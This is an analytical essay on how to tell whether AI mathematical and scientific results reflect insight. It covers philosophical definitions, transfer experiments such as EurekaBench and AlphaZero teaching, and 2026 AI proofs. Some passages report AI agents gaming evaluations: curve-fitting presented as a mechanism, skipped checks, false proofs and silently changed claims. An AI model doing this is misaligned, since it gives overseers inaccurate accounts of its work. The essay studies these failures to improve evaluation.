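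Sarnak expects the system to fail on this conjecture and on most theorems whose known proofs depend on abstract theories. He thinks systems trained on human mathematics will instead produce "elementary statistical derivatives of the theories" people have built, much as the chess program Stockfish extends human opening theory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers a more extreme version, "MathZero", which would start with only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest.

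Success on Sarnak's test would be very strong evidence against retrieval, since the system would have had nothing to retrieve. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because a system could be unable to rebuild decades of algebraic geometry on its own and still have real insight into problems for which the theory exists. Deligne himself built on earlier work, and no mathematician has ever had to pass such a test.

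The test is also hard to run with current systems. Language models learn to reason from human writing, which is full of mathematical theory, so someone would have to build a capable prover that hadn't learned that theory. A system trained only by proving statements in Lean would come closer, but the people who choose its definitions and practice problems could pass on some theory without meaning to. Even if a system passed, people might not understand its proof. Sarnak says that if his prediction is wrong, the effect on mathematics would be dramatic, because we would know that important statements are true without knowing why.

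## What counts as insight

We can test for search by counting candidates, for luck by rerunning the system, and for retrieval by looking for an earlier source. Insight is harder to test for because people disagree about what it is. Sarnak worries that we might learn that important statements are true without learning why. He is assuming a difference between knowing and understanding, which philosophers and mathematicians have described in several ways. Four of their ideas could define insight, but each has awkward cases.

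### Four candidate definitions

The most natural definition of insight is grasping why something is true. The philosopher Michael Strevens, for example, holds that a person understands a phenomenon if they grasp a correct explanation of it. But it is hard to tell grasping an explanation from only feeling that you have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people fully satisfied. Henk de Regt later argued that people can have the feeling of understanding without genuine understanding, or understand without having the feeling. A fluent explanation from a language model raises the same problem, since the model may have learned only what explanations sound like.

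Requiring a correct explanation also has a drawback. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Maxwell first developed his theory of electromagnetism using a mechanical model of tiny vortices. Physicists later discarded the model but kept his equations. Under a strict version of this requirement, Maxwell didn't understand electromagnetism when he wrote the equations down.

We could also replace grasping with abilities that we can test. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills lists several. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases where the reasons are different. For De Regt, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. In both accounts, understanding lets people answer new "what if" questions.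 A theorem couldn't have been false, so in mathematics these questions have to be about changing the problem. For example, we could ask whether the symmetry behind our record-breaking code still helps if the strings use three symbols instead of two.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) retells a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav that challenges this definition. An imaginary machine called PYTHIAGORA replies "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. It would answer every "what if" question correctly, but nobody would learn a method from it or see how one problem connects to another. Rav concludes that mathematicians would still need proofs.

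A third candidate is compression. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Shalyt and colleagues similarly judge a discovery in physics by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure. Kepler's third law is a good example. If T is the length of a planet's year in Earth years, and a is its average distance from the Sun in units of Earth's distance, then

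T² = a³.

One line replaces a table of separate figures for the planets. But it can't tell us what would happen if the Sun were four times as heavy. For that we need Newton's version,

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM),

where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. A planet at Earth's distance would then have a year half as long. Kepler's law compresses the data about as well as Newton's does for our own solar system, so compression alone misses something.

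In a more extreme case, a short program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one with Lean's kernel. Given unlimited time, it would print every theorem that Lean can prove. Few descriptions of mathematics are shorter than this program, but it explains none of the theorems it prints.

The last candidate is that an insight is an idea others can reuse. The mathematician William Thurston defended a similar view in 1994 in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where he argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. He compared results without understanding to printing a table of the first 10,000 primes and then realising that one hadn't wanted the table. He wrote that a breakthrough usually brings a new way of thinking, and that "effective ways of thinking can usually be applied in more than one situation".

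Thurston's own career contains a counterexample to the idea that insight requires reuse. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and people wanted understanding and credit of their own, not just his answers. Under that requirement, whether his work counted as insight would depend partly on his writing style and other people's career plans.

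People can also reuse a result without knowing any of the ideas behind it. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if it were proved, mathematicians could drop that assumption without knowing anything about the proof.

We should be careful about using Thurston as an authority on AI. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often quote his essay out of context. He wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised his best-known work for relying on hints instead of a fully published proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn answered that there are many levels of understanding, and that someone of Thurston's extraordinary ability should hesitate to generalise from what satisfied him. Their point is fair for explanations too, because one that satisfies an expert may be useless to a student.

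### The system, the result and the reader

De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) observe that we can say a theory explains something, but understanding requires someone who understands. For an AI result, we can therefore ask three questions, which can have different answers: whether the system understood anything, whether the published result contains an explanation, and whether the people who read it understand.

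Thurston's later work on three-dimensional spaces shows how insight can stay with the discoverer. He had a clear proof of a major theorem, but most topologists couldn't follow it because "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". Similarly, if an AI system found the symmetry in our coding example but printed only the 4,100 strings, readers would get the record without the idea behind it.

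Something like this may have happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In the note he released with the proof, Alpöge (2026) describes a step where he and Claude needed to chain together many copies of a construction called a theta lift. For a sum over whole numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, by analogy with an older argument in a simpler setting. The suggestion astonished Alpöge and does look like insight, but he picked it as the most striking of "tens" of such moments, so we can't rule out a lucky guess.

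Readers' understanding certainly lagged behind the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge hadn't mastered the surrounding mathematics when he released the proof. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, calls the gap between a certified truth and a full account of it an "understanding debt". The Lean code contains every step of the argument, so in one sense it contains all the reasons, but a reader who can't tell which of its 17 million lines matter doesn't have an explanation.

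People can also learn a principle from a search that understood nothing. The Ramanujan Machine is a project whose programs test huge numbers of candidate formulas for constants such as π and e, and keep those that agree with the constant to many digits. One of its early finds was

e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

The programs gave no reason for any of the formulas. But the researchers studied the patterns among them and discovered a new structure, the conservative matrix field. Shalyt and colleagues report that it unifies many formulas that mathematicians had found separately over the centuries.

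A failed proof can still teach someone something. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he rebuilt it in Lean with the help of AI agents, he had to state a claim that the manuscript had skipped over. He had assumed that a polynomial that isn't the square of another polynomial never takes square values. This is false for t² + 1, which isn't the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. He did not prove the theorem, but he now knows exactly which statement would be enough to prove it.

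### From first proof to textbook

How does insight get from a proof to the people who could use it? Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time it turns out to be inadequate. He ends up with a pipeline of five stages:

1. **Proof generation.** Someone finds a proof. Pursued alone, this goal produces many wrong proofs.
2. **Verification.** Someone confirms that the proof is correct, though possibly nobody understands it.
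3. **Exposition.** Someone explains the proof clearly and relates it to earlier work.
4. **Acceptance.** Other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Textbook theory.** The field restates the result in its natural generality, finds "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teaches it to students.

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. He adds that AI systems depend on it, because the theories they were trained on came out of this process.

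In the past, progress at one stage usually came with progress at the others. A person who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, trained students in it and wrote it up, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of everything else they wanted. Tao expects this to stop working because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue achievements that are easy to advertise. He predicts that, without changes, proofs will accumulate faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs faster than people can explain them.

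In a paper by a human author, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the difficulty lies. Tao worries that AI will remove these signs as it polishes the text, making it easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, and he credits the struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought.

Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that the stages could become separated even without AI, though AI changes how often this can happen. He was proving theorems faster than he could write them up, and the field shrank.

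Two results from 2026 moved through the pipeline at very different speeds. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line. In August, a version of Claude proved that more than 67.25 percent of them do. Three weeks later, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri gave a talk on the result in Bonn for a general mathematical audience. The reference list of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) includes a new proof by Lamzouri and an October paper that raises the figure to 67.35 percent. So the result had reached the fourth stage within about two months. This is good evidence that the published work contained ideas people could use, but not that Claude understood them.

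The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed verification in a day, but work on it then slowed down. Fukui reports that a rewritten version appeared five days after the release. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is about 150 times shorter than the original. An early 265-page guide reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but didn't prove them. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

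*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important. Andrew Wiles's methods later helped others prove a much more general statement about elliptic curves. Knowing only that Fermat's theorem was true would not have helped them do this.

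### Whether people withdraw the word when machines succeed

Some people suspect that "insight" just means whatever machines can't do yet. Top-level chess seemed to require it until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching far more positions than any person could. The neuroscientist Tony Zador describes a similar reversal in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Many people thought proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a deep new insight. In March 2026 Tao expected a proof to depend on new mathematics or a new link between fields, and in October he said AI still couldn't touch the problem. Five weeks later Alpöge and Claude had a proof, and as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador now compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute force.

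That comparison is weak evidence about how Claude found the proof. Zador says he isn't a mathematician, and Alpöge's note describes reasoning by analogy. But the suspicion about the word is partly justified. When a machine solves a problem that we thought required insight, either the machine had insight or the problem didn't require it. We can't tell which from the success alone, and it is tempting to always assume that the problem didn't require insight.

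Sometimes a machine's success does show that a task can be done without the insight people thought it required. Deep Blue showed that a player can win at chess without thinking like a grandmaster. It was reasonable to learn from that, but changing the test for insight after seeing who passed would be cheating. Evaluators should fix the test in advance and apply it to people as well, some of whom will fail. For example, a mathematician who tries 40 standard tricks until one works may not understand why it did.

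A loose test can also make a machine seem more insightful than it is. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Geordie Williamson argues that any system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding. His example is a missing symbol in a proof from a graduate geometry textbook, which a reader can fill in only by following the argument. But a model that had memorised the textbook would fill it in too. The example would be more convincing with a proof the model had never seen.

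### Recombining old ideas

Should we deny that a system had insight if it only combined ideas that people already had? Alpöge writes that the Riemann proof grew from combining two existing ideas and descends from an older argument by Stepanov. Anthropic described the August result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

By that standard, though, few people have ever had an insight either. Thurston lists about ten existing theories that contributed to his work on three-dimensional spaces, including hyperbolic geometry, which was about 150 years old. Combining them still went against 30 years of work in topology and surprised people in the field.

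Combining known techniques can be hard. Suppose a field has 1,000 of them, and a proof uses four in the right order. There are 1,000⁴, or about 2⁴⁰, possible sequences. Someone who knows every technique still needs about 40 bits of information to pick the right sequence, and that information could come from search, luck or insight.

So novelty helps us rule out retrieval, but it is the wrong test for insight. Nearly all of the trillion combinations are new but useless. A student who works out for herself why there are infinitely many primes has a real insight, even though the theorem is 2,300 years old.

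The objection doesn't apply to every discovery, because not all discoveries recombine existing parts. Calculus, for example, gave physicists a new language. In a table of discoveries in physics, Shalyt and colleagues put a question mark where a new mathematical framework from an AI system would go.

### A working definition

From here on, *insight* means understanding that meets two conditions:

- **Transfer.** Whoever has it does better, at the same cost, on new problems that share the principle but not the surface form.
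- **Explanation.** They can say why the result holds, clearly enough to show which conditions matter and which could change.

The explanation should also predict where the result will transfer. Suppose the system's explanation for its coding record relies on a symmetry that exists only when the string length is divisible by 7. The system should then do unusually well at lengths 21 and 28, and no better than before at 22. If it does equally well at all three, the symmetry is probably not what is helping.

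Neither applying a method to other problems nor explaining why it works is enough alone to count as insight. The evolved hexagon-packing program also worked for other numbers of hexagons, but it came with no explanation of why. A language model can write a convincing explanation of a method that it can't apply to anything else. We can also use both conditions for readers of a published result, by checking whether people, or another AI system, solve related problems better after reading it.

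The definition excludes some things that deserve to be called insight. A clever argument may explain one problem perfectly but help with no other. Some understanding is hard to put into words, as Thurston found when he tried to share his mental pictures. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics that they can pass to one another but not explain to people. Such a system would pass the transfer test but fail the explanation test, even if its understanding were deep.

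It also takes the problem as given. Shalyt and colleagues think the most important skill missing from AI in physics is asking the right questions. A system could meet both conditions on every problem people gave it without ever posing a good one itself.

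## Experiments on whether understanding transfers

Kepler's laws only describe orbits, while Newton's explain them. Researchers have used this contrast to test whether a model that predicts orbits well has also learned a principle it can apply to other problems. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on AI agents that do their own experiments and on people who learn from an AI system.

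### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The network learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

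They then gave the network some further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. By Newton's law,

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

the force depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them. A network that already used these quantities to predict orbits should need few examples. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues supplied the true forces at 1 percent of the positions, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all.

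As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The control had an advantage over the network, which couldn't infer a planet's mass from its positions because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. They partly compensated by including two true forces from each test system in the further training. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter, and the network still did badly.

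Vafa and colleagues had more mixed results on the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had apparently learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves. Some of that learning did transfer to a new task, though. A transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time about which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training.

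Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3 (from OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, but the prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed this could calculate the other 440 forces by dividing a constant by the square of the planet's distance from its sun. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and all three models are now well behind the best ones.

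*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to its design. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and computing the force requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to small errors.

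They also varied how many past positions the network could use, then measured how well a simple linear formula could read two things from its internal activity: the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's account, and the force, as in Newton's. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The physics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

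next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that gets only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that gets 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend the curve. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. So anyone who picked the most accurate predictor would have picked the network that represented forces less well.

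This only partly rebuts Vafa and colleagues. It shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but Liu and colleagues didn't retrain their network on a new task, so we don't know whether it would use the forces elsewhere. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two, so people had supplied an important part of the idea before the network found the force.

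### EurekaBench

Unlike the orbit network, an agent can choose its own experiments and write an explanation. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' explanations support further insights. Its 26 tasks, created with ten scientists, cover neuroscience (10), astrophysics (7), plasma physics (3), computer science (3), geophysics (2) and chemistry (1).

Each task starts with a puzzling observation. In one, two models of turbulence in a planned fusion reactor agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but disagree by a factor of two on how much power the reactor will produce. The agent has four hours and up to 1,000 steps to investigate, usually with a simulator. It then submits a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. Geng and colleagues score the submission in three ways:

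- **Constraint tests** check that the mechanism doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field.
- **Prediction** measures how accurately the program predicts data that the agent hasn't seen.
- **Insight** is the share of yes-or-no questions, 306 across all tasks, for which the mechanism supports a full explanation. For a task on Antarctic ice shelves, one topic is why ice deforms differently under compression and stretching.

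Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score the constraints and the insight questions. They can use the simulator to work out what a mechanism implies, but they can't change the mechanism or answer from their own knowledge. The human scores come from the mechanisms that scientists have found so far:

| System | Prediction | Insight | Tasks with a failed constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
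| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best two agents' average prediction scores came within 1.4 points of the human scientists' average but did not beat it, so these averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that agents surpass human scientists on prediction. The agents may have done better than people on some individual tasks.

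The gap on insight is much larger, but the comparison favours people. Geng and colleagues wrote many of the questions from insights that scientists had already published, then scored those scientists' mechanisms on them. An agent would get no credit for an equally valuable discovery that wasn't on the list. The human score is below 100 percent partly because the list also includes open questions and ideas suggested by the experts.

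When Geng and colleagues put the insight questions into Claude Fable 5.1's instructions for two tasks, the contribution of insight to its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. So some of the gap may come from not knowing which questions people find interesting. Choosing those questions is also a scientific skill, but a different one from answering them.

The agents also had far less time. A run of Claude Fable 5.1 lasted four hours and cost about $24, while the human mechanisms came from long research programmes. The scores therefore indicate what a short, cheap run produces, but not what the same agent could do in a month.

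The AI judges probably made the agents look better than they were. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent under a stricter rule that counted only insights the agent had stated and deliberately tested. Nearly half of its original credit depended on a judge working out consequences that the agent hadn't established. Human experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the judges had been too generous in places. A fusion researcher rated Claude Fable 5.1's reactor submission the best of those reviewed, but compared it to the work of a master's student. Both judges were also among the agents tested, which could bias the comparison between companies.

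Geng and colleagues blocked the source papers during the runs, but the papers may have been in the models' training data. Such contamination would also have raised the agents' scores, so it can't explain why they did worse than people, though it could mean that some of their insights came from those papers.

Unclear tasks may have caused some of the low scores. In a task about how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra reported that neither the instructions nor the simulator's documentation defined the signals it was supposed to predict. It submitted what it called "a checkpoint, not a successful scientific or executable submission".

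The comparisons between agents are more convincing than the one with people, because every agent had the same questions and time limit. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on prediction but differed by 13 points on insight. In astrophysics, the five Claude and GPT agents scored between 67.1 and 69.8 percent on prediction, but between 33.6 and 63.4 percent on insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same task, the better predictor had the lower insight score about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two scores were unrelated.

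The agents' logs help explain why the link is weak. In a task about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the simulation matched the target, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism. In the reactor task, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that one of its results might be a numerical artefact but didn't run the test that would have shown whether it was.

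*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a similar example from nuclear physics. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max found the best-fitting law for how gold absorbs neutrons, which fit better than the strongest published baseline. But the law included a second absorption peak that isn't in the data and met only two of the five criteria for scientific validity.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

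Insight can also transfer from a machine to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person.

For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns v that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected:

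v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected).

They called each such pattern a concept and collected example positions for it. To find concepts worth teaching, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on these positions and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could describe just as well using patterns from human games.

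Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
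| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but that seems too small, since the counts of gains, ties and losses imply at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

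It's less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or just learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero moves would have helped settle the question. The experiment with the weaker AlphaZero did include this comparison, and the weaker AlphaZero learned a concept faster from positions chosen for that concept than from random ones. But the chosen positions also improved its play in random positions more, so they may simply have been better training material overall.

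One puzzle shows how such a move can be explained. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. The explanation therefore identifies the condition the sacrifice depends on, but people had to put it into words because AlphaZero supplied only moves. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterwards.

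An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), describes a lesson that failed with one grandmaster. AlphaZero often prefers space and active pieces to winning back a lost pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle because the opponent could keep the extra pawn.

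### Four other tests

Researchers can also test for understanding without building a benchmark like EurekaBench or recruiting world champions. These tests work for people as well as for AI systems:

| Test | What a pass suggests | What a fail suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a solved problem so that the old method needs changing | The solver can adapt the idea | The solver had memorised the method, or the new problem is simply harder |
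| Remove an assumption that the proof needs | The solver can tell what the assumption does | The solver copies the form of the argument, or is just following instructions |
| Ask in advance where the method will stop working | The explanation picks out the conditions that matter | The explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if the method works |
| Check whether later papers use the idea | The published work contains an idea that others can use | The idea is narrow, badly explained or still too new |

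**Altered problems.** How much a problem is changed affects what the test can show. Suppose a system can find all pairs of positive whole numbers with xy = 36 by listing the divisors of 36. Changing 36 to 48 rules out a memorised answer, but the same method still works. The equation xy = x + y + 35 is a better test, because the solver first has to rewrite it as (x − 1)(y − 1) = 36. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes this distinction and alters competition problems so that the original reasoning no longer applies. *MatheMagic* (2025) instead changes the rules of arithmetic, for example by replacing a result with its remainder after division by some number.

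In physics simulations, researchers can alter the laws. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real laws with altered versions that agents investigate through the same interface, so a system that only recalls the textbook law should do well on the real laws and badly on the altered ones. Its simulations have no measurement noise, which makes them easier than real experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) includes noise, and its agents must work out invented force laws by releasing particles and watching how they move.

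A lower score on the altered version doesn't prove memorisation, since unfamiliar problems are often harder. Researchers can check whether the altered version is harder by testing people who have seen neither version. If those people find both equally difficult but the AI system does much worse on the altered one, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight AI-written proofs, each with an unjustified premise. One proof used a real theorem that holds only in a simpler setting, although the question was about the difference between the two settings. An automated check for such premises caught only four of the eight.

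Newer models are much better at admitting failure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models try to prove false claims, many of them conjectures that recent papers have refuted. A model gets three points for saying that the claim is false, two for admitting that it can't prove the claim or for openly changing it, one for changing it without saying so, and none for a false proof. A model that always admitted it couldn't prove the claim would score 66.7 percent. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 54.2 percent.

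GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proofs in 168 responses to that edition. It identified the claim as false in 77 of them and reported that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. Dekoninck and colleagues rightly treat the absence of false proofs as good news for anyone who has to check AI proofs, but only the 77 responses count as passes on a test of understanding.

The wording of the request can also affect the result. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that a small Qwen model usually tried to prove whatever it was asked to. When the researchers reversed the false statements and asked for proofs of the true ones, the model followed the instruction 97.7 percent of the time. A model that tries to prove a false statement may therefore be following instructions more than showing a mistaken belief. A fairer prompt would ask whether the theorem still holds without the assumption and, if not, which step of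 the proof fails.

**Predicted failures.** Before any further runs, we could ask the system in our coding example to list the string lengths at which its symmetry should help. We could then test some lengths it listed and some it left out. Testing both matters because a system that predicts failure almost everywhere will rarely look overconfident.

There is little evidence yet on how well AI systems' understanding transfers. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) placed language models in simulated worlds with altered physics and gave them no hint that anything was unusual. Some models noticed an anomaly but didn't investigate it. Others partly identified the altered law but didn't work out the conditions under which it applied.

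GPT-6 Astra did better in one of the EurekaBench tasks, on how a worm's nervous system organises its activity. The agent found two simulated circuits that gave its mechanism identical inputs but produced different activity in the neuron it was trying to explain. It concluded that the mechanism couldn't hold for every circuit, and reported where the mechanism worked well and less well. Geng and colleagues list this submission among the failures because it explained only part of the original puzzle. The submission is still good evidence that the agent could find the limits of its own explanation, though it found them by experiment rather than predicting them.

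**Reuse by others** is the most realistic of the four tests, but also the slowest and hardest to interpret. A citation alone doesn't count, so we would need to find a later proof that uses the same method on a different problem. People can now begin to do this with the AI proofs of 2026. Chess players have had longer to absorb AlphaZero's ideas. Analysts have identified habits such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board, but players might have adopted these from other strong programs or from one another.

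For a faster answer, researchers could give one group of mathematicians the full AI proof and another group only the statement of the theorem, then ask both to solve the same related problems. If the group with the proof did better, they must have learned something useful from it beyond the fact that the theorem is true. Using AI systems in place of the mathematicians would make the experiment cheap to repeat. BoxingGym, a 2025 benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, similarly tests whether one agent's explanation helps another predict new observations.

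## Three mathematical results examined

Outsiders can seldom run experiments like these on a headline result, because they don't have the model or the computing budget. They have to combine whatever they can learn from the announcement, the proof and later papers. The table shows which way six kinds of observation point:

| Observation | Search | Luck | Retrieval | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
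| The system succeeded within a few attempts | against | against | for | for |
| It used little computing in total | against | neutral | for | for |
| Most reruns succeed | neutral | strongly against | for | for |
| A close earlier source exists | slightly against | slightly against | strongly for | slightly against |
| The system explains the result and predicts where the method fails | against | against | slightly against | strongly for |
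| Other people reuse the method on different problems | slightly against | neutral | neutral | slightly for |

The opposite observation supports the opposite conclusion, though often less strongly. For example, failing to find an earlier source is weaker evidence than finding one. Cost has its own row because a single attempt by an agent can involve a lot of trial and error. Reuse alone is weak evidence because readers may have supplied the understanding, as they did with the Ramanujan Machine's formulas.

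### Turning observations into odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the rows. We start with prior odds for each origin, then multiply them by the probability of each observation if that origin were the true one. Here is the calculation for the record-breaking code with 4,100 strings. All the inputs are invented:

| | Search | Luck | Retrieval | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
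| Probability that most cheap reruns succeed | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that experts find no earlier source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the system correctly predicts which other lengths will work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.027 | 0.0009 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Posterior probability | 7.5% | 0.3% | 17% | 75% |

The probability of insight rises from 10 to 75 percent. Without the successful predictions it would have reached only 44 percent, with retrieval at 29 and search at 26, so the prediction test is worth running. Multiplying the rows assumes that the observations are independent for a given origin. "Few attempts" and "little computing" are nearly the same fact, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence.

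The calculation also assumes that a result has a single origin, but real results usually have several. The percentages for the three results below therefore divide the credit among origins, according to how much of the success depended on each. They are rough judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably change most of them by 10 or 15 points.

### The unit distance conjecture

If we place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². With well-chosen spacings, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once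 n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

We can think of Erdős's grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems called number fields. A number field's *degree* measures its complexity. The numbers in Erdős's grid belong to a field of degree 2, while the model's construction lets the degree grow without limit. The construction builds a grid in a high-dimensional space and projects that grid onto the plane.

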